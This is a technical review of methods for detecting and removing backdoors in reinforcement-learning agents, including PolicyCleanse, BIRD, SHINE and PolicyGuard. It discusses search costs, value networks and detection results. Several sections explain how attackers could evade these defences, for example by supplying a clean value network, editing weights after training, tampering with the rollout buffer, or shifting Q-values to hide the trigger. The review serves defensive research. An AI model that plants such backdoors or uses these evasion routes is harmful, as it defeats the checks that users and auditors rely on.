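Not knowing the sequence's length also makes the search harder in other ways. If the victim is still playing normally after 25 steps, the defender can't tell whether the sequence was wrong or unfinished. An image defender doesn't know the size of the patch either, but can start with a large mask that works and let the penalty shrink it. An agent's defender could similarly cut steps from a long sequence that works, but would have to find that sequence first. In practice, trying a fixed number of steps may be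 enough. Guo and colleagues' detector acts for only 10 steps against humanoids, although the planted triggers last 25 by default.

The defender also has to choose when in the episode to begin. A 25-step trigger can start at any of 476 points in a 500-step episode, so this choice multiplies the work by at most a few hundred, which is small beside $10^{203}$. A defender who tries too few starting points can still miss the trigger. Wang and colleagues had to delay the pause in Sumo by about 60 steps to get a good result, so a defender who tested only opening moves would have searched the wrong part of the episode. Longer runs help because 100 steps of play contain 76 25-step sequences, and if the victim keeps failing once triggered, the defender can see that one of them worked.

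A defender who tests a candidate action sequence gets a single outcome for the whole run, which doesn't show which actions contributed to it. They could replace one action at a time with a normal one and replay the game, but a 25-step sequence would require 25 more games, and many more if the outcome depends partly on luck. A search that improves a candidate gradually faces this problem in every round, because each round depends on identifying which actions to keep. A value network might help by scoring each action as it happens.

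### Where the two searches differ

The path from an image trigger to its score runs through one network. With the weights in hand, the defender can differentiate every step of it. The path from an opponent's first action to the victim's defeat also runs through the physics of the game, again and again. Count the victim's memory as part of the state $s$, and treat each reward as depending on the state. The effect of that first action $a_0$ on the total reward $R$ is then

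$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_0} = \sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}$$

Each factor $\partial s_t / \partial s_{t-1}$ depends on both the victim's policy and the simulator, so a defender who has the policy's weights still can't compute it unless the simulator is also differentiable. Even then, a failure that takes dozens of steps would require multiplying dozens of these factors.

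B3D and *DeBackdoor* show that a search can work without exact gradients, so the lack of them can't be the whole explanation. But those methods do need a great many queries that each take little compute. *DeBackdoor* takes 10,000 steps for each class and scores every candidate on 32 images, which makes at least 320,000 evaluations. On one graphics processor, that took about a minute or less per class. If a defender of an agent wanted as many trials, each with 25 steps for the trigger and 50 more to see whether the victim fails, they would have to simulate 24 million steps of the game. The steps within each trial have to run in order. Running many games in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total work.

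The delay can also make a trial less informative for the defender. When an image classifier is close to changing its answer, its probabilities show this immediately, but a victim agent that nearly switches policies and then recovers may show no change in reward. The defender also can't use the technique that lets *AEVA* work from labels alone. *AEVA* starts from images the model already assigns to the target class, whereas the defender of an agent has no recording of the backdoor in action to work backwards from.

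A defender searching for an image patch can set the pixels directly, but a defender in Run to Goal can only move an opponent's joints and let the simulator produce the 380 numbers the victim observes. Random joint movements cover the possible behaviours poorly. If each joint gets a random push of −1, 0 or 1 at each of 25 steps, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the average for a given joint exceeds 0.5 only about once in a thousand sequences. A sustained lean to one side, which needs several joints to move in coordination, would almost never come up, though an attacker could easily choose it. However, many slightly different action sequences produce nearly the same movement, so a defender who gets the movement roughly right may not need the exact numbers.

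Because starting positions are random, the same actions can lead to a different game under another environment seed, so a sequence that works once may fail the next time. Similarly, an image trigger has to work on many different photographs, so defenders of image classifiers average over a batch. Defenders of agents can average over seeds, but the main difference is that this takes more computation, since each extra seed requires a whole game rather than the single evaluation needed for an extra photograph.

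Finally, an agent has no list of target classes. In Neural Cleanse, the 42 clean traffic-sign classes serve as a comparison group for the infected one. A single agent has no such group, so the defender needs another baseline. Guo and colleagues adapt the anomaly index for their ant agents. They record the agent's reward 500 times against an idle opponent and set a threshold at an index of 4. This works only if failure shows up in the reward. But having no list also saves effort, because the defender runs one search for anything that makes the agent lose. Neural Cleanse needed 1,283 searches, which took more than five hours, for the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

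Text triggers in language models help to separate these factors, because their length is also unknown to the defender but testing them doesn't involve a long wait. A text trigger is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens, and all the shorter ones add only 0.002% to that. Yet the defender can put a candidate into a prompt and score the reply immediately, without running a simulator or steering an opponent. A defender who has the weights can also use gradients to find promising token swaps, but still has to test them because tokens are discrete. Knowing what to score is harder, because the attacker may have planted any reply and the defender has no short list of replies to try.

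### How many random trials would it take?

A defender could skip all of this and try sequences at random. Let $p$ be the fraction of sequences that activate the backdoor, and $E$ the expected number of trials until one does. The first trial always takes place. With probability $1 - p$ it fails, and the defender is back where they started:

$$E = 1 + (1 - p)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

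If one sequence in a hundred works, the defender needs 100 trials on average, and about 300 to be 95% sure of at least one success.

The average number of trials needed to find a working sequence depends on the fraction of sequences that work, not on the total number. Suppose the victim reacts whenever 5 particular numbers out of the 425 take the right level. The other 420 multiply both the total number of sequences and the number of working sequences by $3^{420}$, so this factor cancels. The fraction is $1/3^5$, and the defender needs 243 trials on average in a space of $10^{203}$ sequences. If 20 particular numbers must be right, the average rises to about 3.5 billion. The dimensions alone don't determine how specific the trigger must be. Guo and colleagues found that the backdoored Sumo agents didn't need a specific trigger, since even the movements of an untrained opponent could set them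 off.

Triggers that work only some of the time take more trials to find. If the right sequence succeeds with probability $q$, the expected number of trials becomes $1/(pq)$. The Pong experiment in *Fox in the Henhouse* had 27 possible triggers, so random guessing would need about 41 trials to find the trigger that worked 65.1% of the time and about 186 to find one that worked 14.5% of the time. Both figures ignore false alarms.

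$p$ also depends on how the defender draws the sequences. If each of the ant's eight joints can take three levels, there are about $10^{114}$ possible 30-step sequences, and Wang and colleagues' pause is one of them. The pause repeats a single action 30 times, so a defender who tries only sequences of that kind has $3^8$, or 6,561, candidates and can test them all.

*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) calculates how many queries a random search needs for a classifier when each test is noisy. Suppose 1% of candidates work, the defender accepts a 5% risk of failure, and every candidate's success rate is at least 20 percentage points above or below the threshold for "working". The paper's formula then gives 369 candidates with 129 tests each, or about 47,600 queries. This number is sufficient rather than minimal, but it shows how much of the testing can go into judging candidates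 rather than finding them. Each test uses one image for a classifier, but would take one game for an agent.

A defender who learns from each failure can do much better than random search if the failures are informative. Hwang and Seok demonstrate this with two families of backdoored classifiers. Each candidate trigger works on the same models in both families, and each query returns each label with the same overall frequency (the "marginals" of the title). The families differ only in which models return which wrong label. In the fast family, the wrong labels let the defender halve the main group of suspects with each query, while in the slow family an unlucky defender rules out only one suspect per query. The table gives the number of queries needed to guarantee success.

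| Possible models | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, if the defender learns only "hit" or "miss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

Both families are deliberate constructions, and real classifiers may not resemble either. But the last column shows a real danger for anyone testing an agent. If the victim responds only to the exact trigger sequence, its reward reveals only whether the defender tried the right one, so the defender has to rule out candidates one by one.

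The pauses that Wang and colleagues tested suggest that agents respond to near misses. Even a five-step pause lowered the ant's win rate by nine percentage points, and longer pauses generally lowered it more, so a search could in principle use these drops as a guide. But a defender who counted only wins would need about 250 games with the five-step pause and 250 without it before the difference reached two standard errors.

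## Detection with and without the value network

Testing a candidate trigger takes longer on an agent than on an image classifier because the defender can't tell whether a single action is right or wrong until they see its consequences. For example, a robot in Run to Goal that shifts its weight to the left may be dodging its opponent or starting to fall, and the defender has to let the game continue to find out.

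A value network could remove much of this wait. If the reward is 1 for a win, without discounting, the value of a state is the chance of winning from it. The defender could make the opponent stand still for five steps and compare the victim's value estimates before and after. If the estimates are accurate, the defender could detect the nine-point drop in win rate in the ant game after a handful of short trials instead of about 500 complete games. During a longer sequence, the defender could also see which moves had lowered the victim's chances and keep those.

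All this assumes that the value network has learned what happens after the trigger, which depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

### Why the network may be missing

Suppliers can leave out the critic because the agent runs without it, and some release even less. *Plan2Cleanse* points to agents offered only through a query interface, where the user sends an observation and gets back an action. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who receives the final policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. In 2026, *PolicyGuard* repeated the 2022 claim about value networks almost unchanged, but this is not independent support because Junfeng Guo is the first author of both papers.

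A supplier can't ship a Q-learning agent without its value network, because the agent has no separate policy. The network estimates the value of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A query interface could still hide these estimates. Q-learning suits games with a short list of actions, such as Atari games, but is harder to use for MuJoCo robots, whose actions are lists of real numbers. The agents with action-sequence triggers in Guo and colleagues' experiments control such robots, so they are the kind that can run without a value network.

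### BIRD's reasoning

By contrast, *BIRD* (Xuan Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender receives the value network together with the policy. It also assumes that the defender has a clean environment and enough computing power to fine-tune an agent, but not to train one from scratch.

The method relies on how attackers usually plant observation triggers. During training, the attacker shows the agent the trigger and rewards it highly for the wrong action. The value network is trained on the same altered rewards, so it learns to predict a high return whenever the trigger is present.

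Consider an agent that normally earns 0.05 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its ordinary states are worth $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. When the trigger appears, the wrong action earns nothing from the game and leaves the agent in a worse state, worth 4.5, but the attacker adds a reward of 1. The value network then learns that the triggered state is worth

$$1 + 0.99 \times 4.5 = 5.46,$$

which is more than 5, so the agent learns to take the wrong action. Without the attacker's payment, the same action is worth only $0.99 \times 4.5 = 4.46$. The backdoor therefore shows up as a state that the value network rates too highly.

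BIRD looks for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that makes the agent's prospects look as good as possible:

$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_s \rho^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q_\pi(s+\Delta, a)$$

Here $\rho^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, and $Q_\pi$ is the value network's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ there. The policy and the value network both receive the altered observation. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this search doesn't require the defender to guess a target action, because it looks for any change that raises the estimated return.

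### Keeping the search away from noise

Maximising this score alone tends to produce meaningless noise, even for clean agents. Chen and colleagues therefore add two penalties. The first is on size, $R_1 = \sum |\Delta_{ij}|$, because attackers usually keep triggers small. The second is on roughness:

$$R_2 = \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i+1,j} - \Delta_{i,j})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i,j+1} - \Delta_{i,j})^2$$

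A solid 3 × 3 patch and nine separate pixels both have a size of 9 if each of their pixels is changed by 1. Away from the edge of the image, the patch has 12 borders between a changed pixel and an unchanged one, so its roughness is 12, while the nine separate pixels have a roughness of 36. The second penalty is therefore lower for the patch, which is also easier for an attacker to print and stick on a real object.

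BIRD samples the change $\Delta$ to each pixel. It draws a number $p$ between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\alpha + f$, and sets $\Delta = 2p - 1$. If $f = 0$, the average change is zero. If $f = 2\alpha$, the average of $p$ is 1/4, so the average change is −0.5. A small network sets $f$ for each pixel and can use the current state to do so, so in principle the search can follow a trigger that moves around the screen.

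The program draws perturbations, scores them, and makes those with better scores more likely to be drawn. It uses the value network only to calculate scores and takes no gradient through it. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that a gradient could lead the search to an adversarial example for the value network, a small change that inflates the value estimate without affecting what the agent does.

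But this precaution is weaker than it looks. Their update rule, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient of the average score from samples alone:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\eta(p)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(p)\, \nabla_\theta \log B_\theta(p)\big]$$

$B_\theta$ is the distribution that produces the perturbations, and the score $\eta(p)$ includes the value network's estimate for the altered observation. On average, the search still moves towards perturbations that raise this estimate, whether or not they change the agent's behaviour. Sampling makes the search noisier, so it may miss very delicate adversarial examples, but these examples still raise the score.

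### Testing the recovered trigger in the game

The stronger safeguard comes afterwards, when BIRD checks the perturbation against the game's own rewards. The defender runs the agent for several episodes without the perturbation, runs it again with the perturbation at every step, and computes

$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

The numerator is the change in average total reward, and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest reward difference possible in the environment. BIRD classifies the agent as backdoored if $\phi \le -0.9$. Since a high value estimate must coincide with a collapse in actual reward, a perturbation that raises only the value estimate won't cause a false alarm. It may still cause BIRD to miss a backdoor, because the search has settled on the wrong perturbation.

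Chen and colleagues expect clean agents to do no worse with the perturbation, since a value network without a backdoor should give higher values to changes that lead to better actions. But a clean agent might still play badly if the perturbation makes its position look better than it is, for example by hiding a ball in Breakout that is about to get past the paddle. The strict threshold helps to exclude such cases.

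Planted triggers in Atari games do enough damage to meet the threshold. In Breakout, the trigger cut the average score from 298 to 8. Taking 298 as the maximum difference gives $\phi = -0.97$. In Seaquest, the score fell from 1,719 to 146, giving $\phi = -0.92$, which barely meets the threshold.

The threshold is harder to interpret in competitive games. The backdoored agents in You Shall Not Pass won 52.8% of their games without the trigger and 16.5% with it. If $\phi$ measured the change in win rate on a scale from 0 to 1, even a trigger that made the agent lose every game would only reach −0.53. BIRD uses the game's reward instead, so whether an agent can reach −0.9 depends on $\eta_{\max}$ and the size of the rewards for winning and losing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that −0.9 suits agents that play almost optimally and that weaker agents need a different threshold.

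### BIRD's detection results

The main experiments cover nine scenarios: four Atari games, two attacks on StarCraft teams, and three MuJoCo games with BackdooRL agents. In each scenario, Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored policies and five clean ones. They report F1 scores, which combine missed backdoors and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

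BIRD scored 1.000 in one of the StarCraft scenarios and 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert, which is consistent with five correct detections and one false alarm. In You Shall Not Pass it scored 0.667. A detector that flagged all ten policies as backdoored would get the same score, since five correct detections and five false alarms give 10/15. This result is not evidence that BIRD can tell backdoored agents from clean ones in that game.

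The same baseline casts doubt on one of the paper's comparisons. Chen and colleagues replaced their reward test with a test of the recovered trigger's size, tuned the threshold, and reported best scores of 0.571, 0.347 and 0.263 in the same three scenarios. A threshold loose enough to flag every policy would have scored 0.667 in each scenario. The reward test is probably better than trigger size, especially in StarCraft, but these figures exaggerate its advantage.

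They also varied the trigger in Space Invaders, using the same five clean policies each time.

| Change to the attack | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None (3 × 3 square, 10% of states poisoned) | 1.000 |
| Circle | 0.909 |
| Triangle | 1.000 |
| 5 × 5 square | 0.833 |
| 7 × 7 square | 0.889 |
| 20% of states poisoned | 1.000 |
| 40% of states poisoned | 0.889 |

The score of 0.833 is consistent with five hits and two false alarms. A trigger's shape can't affect agents that don't contain it, so the false alarms probably come from randomness in the search. With so few policies, the differences between trigger shapes mean little.

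BIRD's results on action-sequence triggers don't isolate the benefit of a value network either, because the method also changes what the defender searches for. It alters the victim's observations directly, as though an opponent had moved in a certain way, instead of trying out sequences of moves. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger's length or steer an opponent through the physics simulator, but the altered observation may be one that no real opponent could produce. The roughness penalty also makes less sense here, because neighbouring entries in a list of joint angles and speeds need not resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do.

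A direct comparison with *PolicyCleanse* would have been more informative, but Chen and colleagues left it out because *PolicyCleanse* was still a preprint without a public implementation.

### Removing the backdoor, and two adaptive attacks

After detection, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger and retrains the policy with that trigger present. The retraining also keeps the new policy close to the old one in ordinary states. Chen and colleagues then tested the repaired agents with the attacker's original trigger. The average Breakout score rose from 8 to 269, and the win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from 16.5% to 46.7%.

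In You Shall Not Pass, ordinary fine-tuning brought the win rate with the planted trigger to only 18.4%, while retraining with the trigger BIRD recovered, without resetting any neurons, brought it to 29.5%. This difference gives some reason to think that BIRD's search found part of the real backdoor, even though its detection score in that game was poor. Evidently, a search can find a perturbation that helps repair an agent without clearly identifying which agents need repair.

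Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks designed against BIRD, both in Space Invaders. In the first, the trigger changed its shape and position from state to state. This attack hardly tested the defence because it largely failed. It lowered the average score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 in a version with a fixed target action. In the second, the attacker kept the policy's weights small to avoid the highly active neurons that BIRD resets. BIRD still raised the score with the trigger present from 170 to 512.

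Neither attack interferes with the value network. Chen and colleagues recognise that an attacker could supply a benign value network in place of the poisoned one, and they discuss extending their method to this case and to the case where the defender has no value network.

### When the value network carries no trace

BIRD's premise fits attacks like TrojDRL, where one training run produces both the policy and the value network from altered rewards. BackdooRL's Trojan agent instead learns by imitating a winning policy and a failing one, which Wang and colleagues prepare separately. A value network from either policy's training would not estimate the finished Trojan agent's return. The winning policy's training would not teach its value network to rate triggered states highly. The failing policy's value network would have learned from reversed rewards, so it would rate states close to defeat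 more highly, whether or not the trigger had occurred.

Chen and colleagues ran BIRD on such agents in three games, but they don't explain in the main paper where the value networks came from. One could fit a new value network to the finished agent's games, including games with the trigger. If trained on the game's real rewards, this network would give triggered states low values, because the agent goes on to lose. In the example above, it would learn a value of 4.46 instead of 5.46. BIRD looks for high values, so using this network would lead BIRD away from the backdoor. A defender who knew this could search for low values instead, but would first need games that contained the trigger.

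An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes an attack that edits a small number of weights in a finished policy, without training data or rewards. Any value network supplied with that policy would date from before the edit. It would not have learned to assign the trigger a high value, because the agent never received a reward for responding to it.

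The paper tested this attack against BIRD and a second defence, *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which looks for the trigger in recordings of the agent's failures and does not need the agent's value network. The table gives average scores after each defence, with TrojDRL for comparison. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Game | TrojDRL after BIRD | Edited weights after BIRD | TrojDRL after SHINE | Edited weights after SHINE |
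|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275.0 | 16.9 | 330.0 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548.0 | 263.5 | 545.0 | 190.0 |

Both defences worked against TrojDRL and did badly against the edited policies. SHINE doesn't use a value network and failed at least as badly as BIRD, so an outdated value network may not explain BIRD's failure. The scores reflect the whole procedure, from search to retraining, so they don't show whether BIRD failed to find the trigger or failed to remove the backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* attributes the failures to the defences' focus on observations and doesn't mention the value network.

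Another attack in the same paper should leave a trace in the value network. The attacker tampers with the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores recent experience, so that it alters the rewards whenever a white patch appears. Users who train their own agents with this program get a backdoored policy and a value network that learned from the altered rewards, so BIRD might well find the trigger. Removing the backdoor would be harder, because retraining with the same program could plant it again.

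Even a Q-learning agent's value network need not show the backdoor. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest estimate, so subtracting the same amount from every action's estimate changes nothing about its behaviour:

$$\arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) - c(s)\big] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

An attacker could in principle train the network to subtract a large $c(s)$ whenever the trigger is present. The agent would still take the wrong action, but the high value that BIRD looks for would be gone.

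### Training a substitute

A defender who has no value network could train one by watching the suspect agent play. The usual method is to minimise the squared difference between the network's estimate and the return that actually followed:

$$\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{recorded play}} \big(\hat V(s) - G(s)\big)^2$$

If the recordings contain only clean play, no triggered state appears in this sum, so training doesn't determine what the network will predict for one. A small patch of pixels probably won't change its prediction. A trigger like BackdooRL's pause may even raise it, because a motionless opponent is usually easier to beat.

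A substitute value network can learn about the backdoor if the recordings include failures. The defender would need the trigger to produce those failures, but a search for it that sometimes partly succeeds could supply useful examples. *PolicyCleanse* does something similar. Guo and colleagues train an opponent against the suspect agent using PPO, with a standard technique for crediting individual actions that relies on a value estimate. The opponent's reward is mostly the suspect's reward with the sign reversed, so the opponent's value network learns a lot about how much reward the suspect can expect. *PolicyCleanse* therefore doesn't need the supplier's value network, but it trains its own during the search.

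*SHINE* and *PolicyGuard* both build their substitutes from a Gaussian process that reads an episode step by step and predicts its final reward, but they train it on different data and use it for different purposes.

Yuan and colleagues record the agent in the environment where it operates, which an attacker may already have poisoned. Their method weights each step by how much it contributes to the final result, and treats the heavily weighted steps of a lost game as suspect. It then hides as much of the agent's observation at those steps as it can without changing the action. Whatever it can't hide is the likely trigger. The weights recover some of the step-by-step credit that a value network would provide. But if the attacker never uses the trigger while the defender is recording, the method has no triggered failure to explain.

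*PolicyGuard* trains its model, a Gaussian process, on 20,000 episodes of clean play, which contain no triggers. It detects backdoors using the model's uncertainty, which grows for inputs far from the training data, rather than the predicted reward. It treats high uncertainty as a warning that the agent is doing something it didn't do in clean play. This signal is possible because the training data has no triggered examples, though the same lack would ruin an ordinary substitute for the value network. However, uncertainty shows only that a step is unusual, and harmless steps can be unusual too.

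### What each detector needs

The comparison in *Plan2Cleanse* gives each defence a single entry for weights, covering both detection and repair. It therefore lists *PolicyCleanse* as needing the agent's weights, although only the repair does. To remove the backdoor, *PolicyCleanse* finds better actions for the recorded failures and trains the agent to copy the corrected games along with normal ones, which changes its weights.

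BIRD's entry also combines the requirements of two stages, and separating them makes the comparison clearer. BIRD searches by sampling, so this stage needs the policy's action probabilities and the value network's estimates but no gradients from either network. BIRD needs the policy's weights only when it resets neurons and retrains.

| Defence | Supplier's value network | Weights to detect | Weights to repair | Other requirements for detection |
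|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Yes | No | Yes | Clean environment, action probabilities |
| PolicyCleanse | No | No | Yes | Environment with a controllable opponent |
| SHINE | No | Yes | Yes | Recordings that contain triggered failures |
| PolicyGuard | No | No | Does not repair the policy | Clean environment |
| BehaviorGuard | No | No | No | Clean runs, action probabilities |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | No | Simulator |

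BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, and *Plan2Cleanse* can repair an agent's behaviour without access to its weights because they replace suspicious actions while the agent is running. SHINE needs the weights even to find the trigger, since it uses gradients through the policy to decide which parts of an observation to hide.

Some requirements don't fit neatly into these columns. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) look for irregularities in how a policy evaluates its observations. They report that their method also works in environments and network designs that it wasn't trained on. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, the method needs the policy's weights, clean data, and a labelled collection of Trojan and benign agents. An organisation that screens many agents might have such a collection.

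A clean environment is also easier to get in some settings than in others. Anyone can run a MuJoCo game with an ordinary opponent. Yuan and colleagues point out that a clean test for a self-driving car would need a simulator of real roads and traffic, which most users couldn't build. Those users would have to get one from a third party, and an attacker might have access to it too.

BIRD's abstract mentions a pretrained policy and a clean environment but no value network, so a reader could easily overlook the value network and conclude that BIRD works on any downloaded agent.

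### A fact about reinforcement learning, or a choice of threat model?

Guo and colleagues present the missing value network as one of the challenges of detecting backdoors in reinforcement learning. This challenge comes partly from reinforcement learning itself. A classifier has to produce an output that a defender can score, but an actor-critic agent can play a whole game without estimating how well it is doing. The supplier can therefore withhold the value network, which makes that estimate and would be useful to a defender.

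Whether the defender has the value network depends on the threat model. Users who train their own agents and auditors who can inspect a training run normally have it. The assumption that the defender lacks it fits the setting Guo and colleagues chose, but it doesn't hold for backdoored agents in general.

In that setting, getting the value network would help less than their claim suggests. The supplier is the suspected attacker, and an attacker who knows about BIRD can send a clean value network with a backdoored policy. The defender could check the value network against the returns in ordinary games, but a clean one would pass. For BackdooRL agents, which prompted the claim, training doesn't produce a value network for the finished policy.

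## Reward-only detection by training an opponent

A defender without the value network or the policy's weights can still let the suspect agent play and record its rewards. *PolicyCleanse*, which needs little more than this, trains a new opponent against the suspect and rewards the opponent for making the suspect fail. If the opponent makes a few moves and then stands still, and the suspect collapses anyway, the suspect probably has a backdoor.

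### One training game

The defender freezes the suspect agent, called the target, so that it keeps playing but no longer learns. Training the opponent is then an ordinary one-player problem, which Guo and colleagues solve with PPO. The opponent's policy is a network with two layers of 64 neurons.

Each training game has two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent acts for $N$ steps and receives the target's reward at each step with the sign reversed. In the observing phase, it stands idle for $M = 50$ steps while the program adds up the target's rewards. If the target does abnormally badly in this phase, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise it gets a penalty of 1,000. The opponent learns to maximise

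$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_T^{(t)} + \gamma^N R^{(N)}$$

where $R_T^{(t)}$ is the target's reward at step $t$ and $R^{(N)}$ is the bonus or penalty. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $N = 10$, the bonus is still worth 951 at the first move.

Suppose red is the opponent in the humanoid version of Run to Goal. It leans and swings an arm for ten steps, then stops. Blue keeps running normally for a while, then stumbles and falls at step 45. Red receives the bonus, and PPO makes those ten moves more likely in the next game.

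This procedure doesn't require a list of possible sequences, because the opponent tries its own and adjusts them based on the results. It also doesn't need the target's value network, since the actual rewards show whether the target is failing.

The idle phase allows for the delay between trigger and failure, since judging the target at the end of the performing phase would often be too early. Waiting works because a triggered agent does badly even against an opponent that stands still. An idle opponent is also less likely to knock the target over, so a fall during this phase is more likely to be caused by the target's own behavior.

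The test for abnormal behavior depends on the agent's body. For humanoids, Guo and colleagues check whether the target has fallen. Even a failing ant usually takes far more than 50 steps to lose, so for ants they have to look for a drop in reward. They use the anomaly index to compare the target's total reward with 500 totals recorded against an idle opponent.

The reference games for ants could hide a backdoor triggered by an opponent standing still, which was Wang and colleagues' main trigger. An ant with that backdoor would already be failing in many of the 500 reference games, so its failures during the search might look normal. Guo and colleagues gave each Trojan agent different random trigger actions, so their experiments don't cover this case. A defender could avoid the problem by recording the reference games against an opponent that plays normally.

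### Repeating the search from other starting positions

The defender trains each opponent on a different environment seed and keeps that seed fixed during training, because a different starting position can amount to a different game. The trigger detection success rate is the share of seeds on which the search finds a working trigger.

The first version of the paper, *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022), explains that one seed isn't enough because the backdoor activates from only about 70% of starting states. A search could therefore fail even if the opponent performed the planted trigger exactly.

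The two versions also differ in when the defender calls an agent infected. The first requires a success rate above a threshold such as 10%, while the published version requires only one successful seed. The newer rule catches more backdoors, but a single false trigger is enough to misclassify a clean agent, and this risk grows with every seed the defender adds.

### What guides the opponent towards a trigger

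Guo and colleagues released the first version in February 2022 and called the detector TrojanSeeker. They based the method on an experiment in which they randomly changed the actions in planted triggers by larger and larger amounts and showed the altered sequences to the Trojan agents. The agents still failed when the actions were close to the trigger, and the failure rate fell gradually as the changes grew, a pattern they called "smooth degradation". A search can therefore succeed by getting close to the trigger, without reproducing it.

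The published version no longer uses this observation to motivate the method. It relies instead on a noticeable drop in a triggered agent's total reward after a number of steps. The defender can use this drop to recognise a working trigger, but it doesn't explain why the opponent would find one.

The bonus is all or nothing, so until the opponent first sets off the backdoor, every game ends with the same penalty of 1,000. PPO can't learn from a constant penalty which moves were better. Before the first success, the only guidance comes from the target's rewards during the performing phase. For humanoids, this phase lasts ten steps, but a failure takes about 40 to become visible. The bonus is very informative after the first success, but by then the defender may already have a working trigger.

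The first success therefore probably depends a good deal on exploration. Smooth degradation helps because it increases the fraction of sequences that work. The opponent may also explore better than it would with purely random moves, because a policy network can come to push a joint the same way for several steps in a row.

Chen and colleagues point out in *Plan2Cleanse* that Guo and colleagues never tried random search on Trojan agents, which would have shown how much the learning contributes. When Chen and colleagues ran that comparison, the trained opponent did far better than random moves against humanoids but hardly any better against ants.

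### Results on Trojan and benign agents

Guo and colleagues tested the detector in the four games from the BackdooRL experiments, with 50 Trojan and 50 benign agents in each. At least 20% of the games used to train each Trojan agent contained a trigger. Guo and colleagues also tried dozens of times to plant a backdoor in an ant that plays Sumo against another ant, but the Trojan ant mostly stood still, and many games ended in ties. Wang and colleagues, whom they consulted, attributed this to the ant's stability.

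The published version adds two kinds of Trojan agent, one that acts at random when triggered and one that stands still. Neither uses a policy trained to fail quickly. In tests that included these agents, across 500 seeds, the search found a trigger within 2,000 training iterations on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. It found no triggers in benign agents.

The lowest rates probably come from the two variants, which were harder to detect. The first version tested only the fast-failing agents and reported a success rate of at least 46.7%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the variants fail, which is at most 39.4% of the time for ants and 75.9% for humanoids. The variants' slower failures may also matter, because some would come after the 50-step observing phase. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents that stopped acting took between 61 and 110 steps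 on average to lose the humanoid games, and 266 to lose the ant game.

Many individual searches failed, but Guo and colleagues classified every agent correctly within 2,500 iterations by pooling several seeds. To measure how many seeds this takes, they used 50 models and 1,000 random draws of seeds for each. With one seed, the detector identified about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the four games. With three or more, it identified all of them.

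The improvement is about what one would expect if each seed gave an independent chance of success. With success rate $r$, the chance that at least one of $K$ seeds works is

$$1 - (1 - r)^K$$

For $r = 0.8$ and $K = 3$, this comes to 99.2%. But three seeds would not be enough for the agents that are hardest to detect.

| Success rate per seed | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
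| 11.6% (lowest for ants) | 11.6% | 30.9% | 70.9% | 95.4% |
| 36.6% (lowest for humanoids) | 36.6% | 74.5% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 80% (three games in the seed test) | 80.0% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A defender who doesn't know how the backdoor behaves should therefore plan for dozens of seeds. Even that might not be enough for an unusual agent, because an average success rate can hide a few agents whose backdoors work from very few starting positions.

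The 80% success rate is higher than some of the rates at 2,000 iterations, probably because training was longer. Chen and colleagues associate the 80% reported for humanoids with 3,000 games per seed.

### The cost of a search

Most of the computation goes into simulating games. If one iteration is one game, as Chen and colleagues assume when they match budgets, a search against a humanoid takes 2,000 games of 60 steps, or 120,000 steps per seed and 360,000 for three seeds. This is far below the 24 million steps that a search with as many trials as *DeBackdoor* would need.

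Testing in the ant game takes more steps because the performing phase lasts 40 steps. Each seed takes 180,000 steps, and the 500 reference games add another 25,000. A defender would need about 4.5 million steps to run the 25 seeds in the table. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

The opponent's network adds little computation. For a humanoid, it has 380 inputs, 17 outputs and about 30,000 weights. The defender also has to run the target at every step, so a much larger target would require more computation even if the number of games stayed the same.

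These totals leave out the work of choosing the settings. Guo and colleagues picked $N$ partly by looking at a separate set of Trojan agents. Someone who has downloaded a single policy has no such set and might need to try several values of $N$.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The opponent usually finds a pseudo trigger instead of the attacker's own sequence. Guo and colleagues say this happens because a model trained to recognise a trigger may not learn its exact form, which is also the explanation given for the pseudo triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers.

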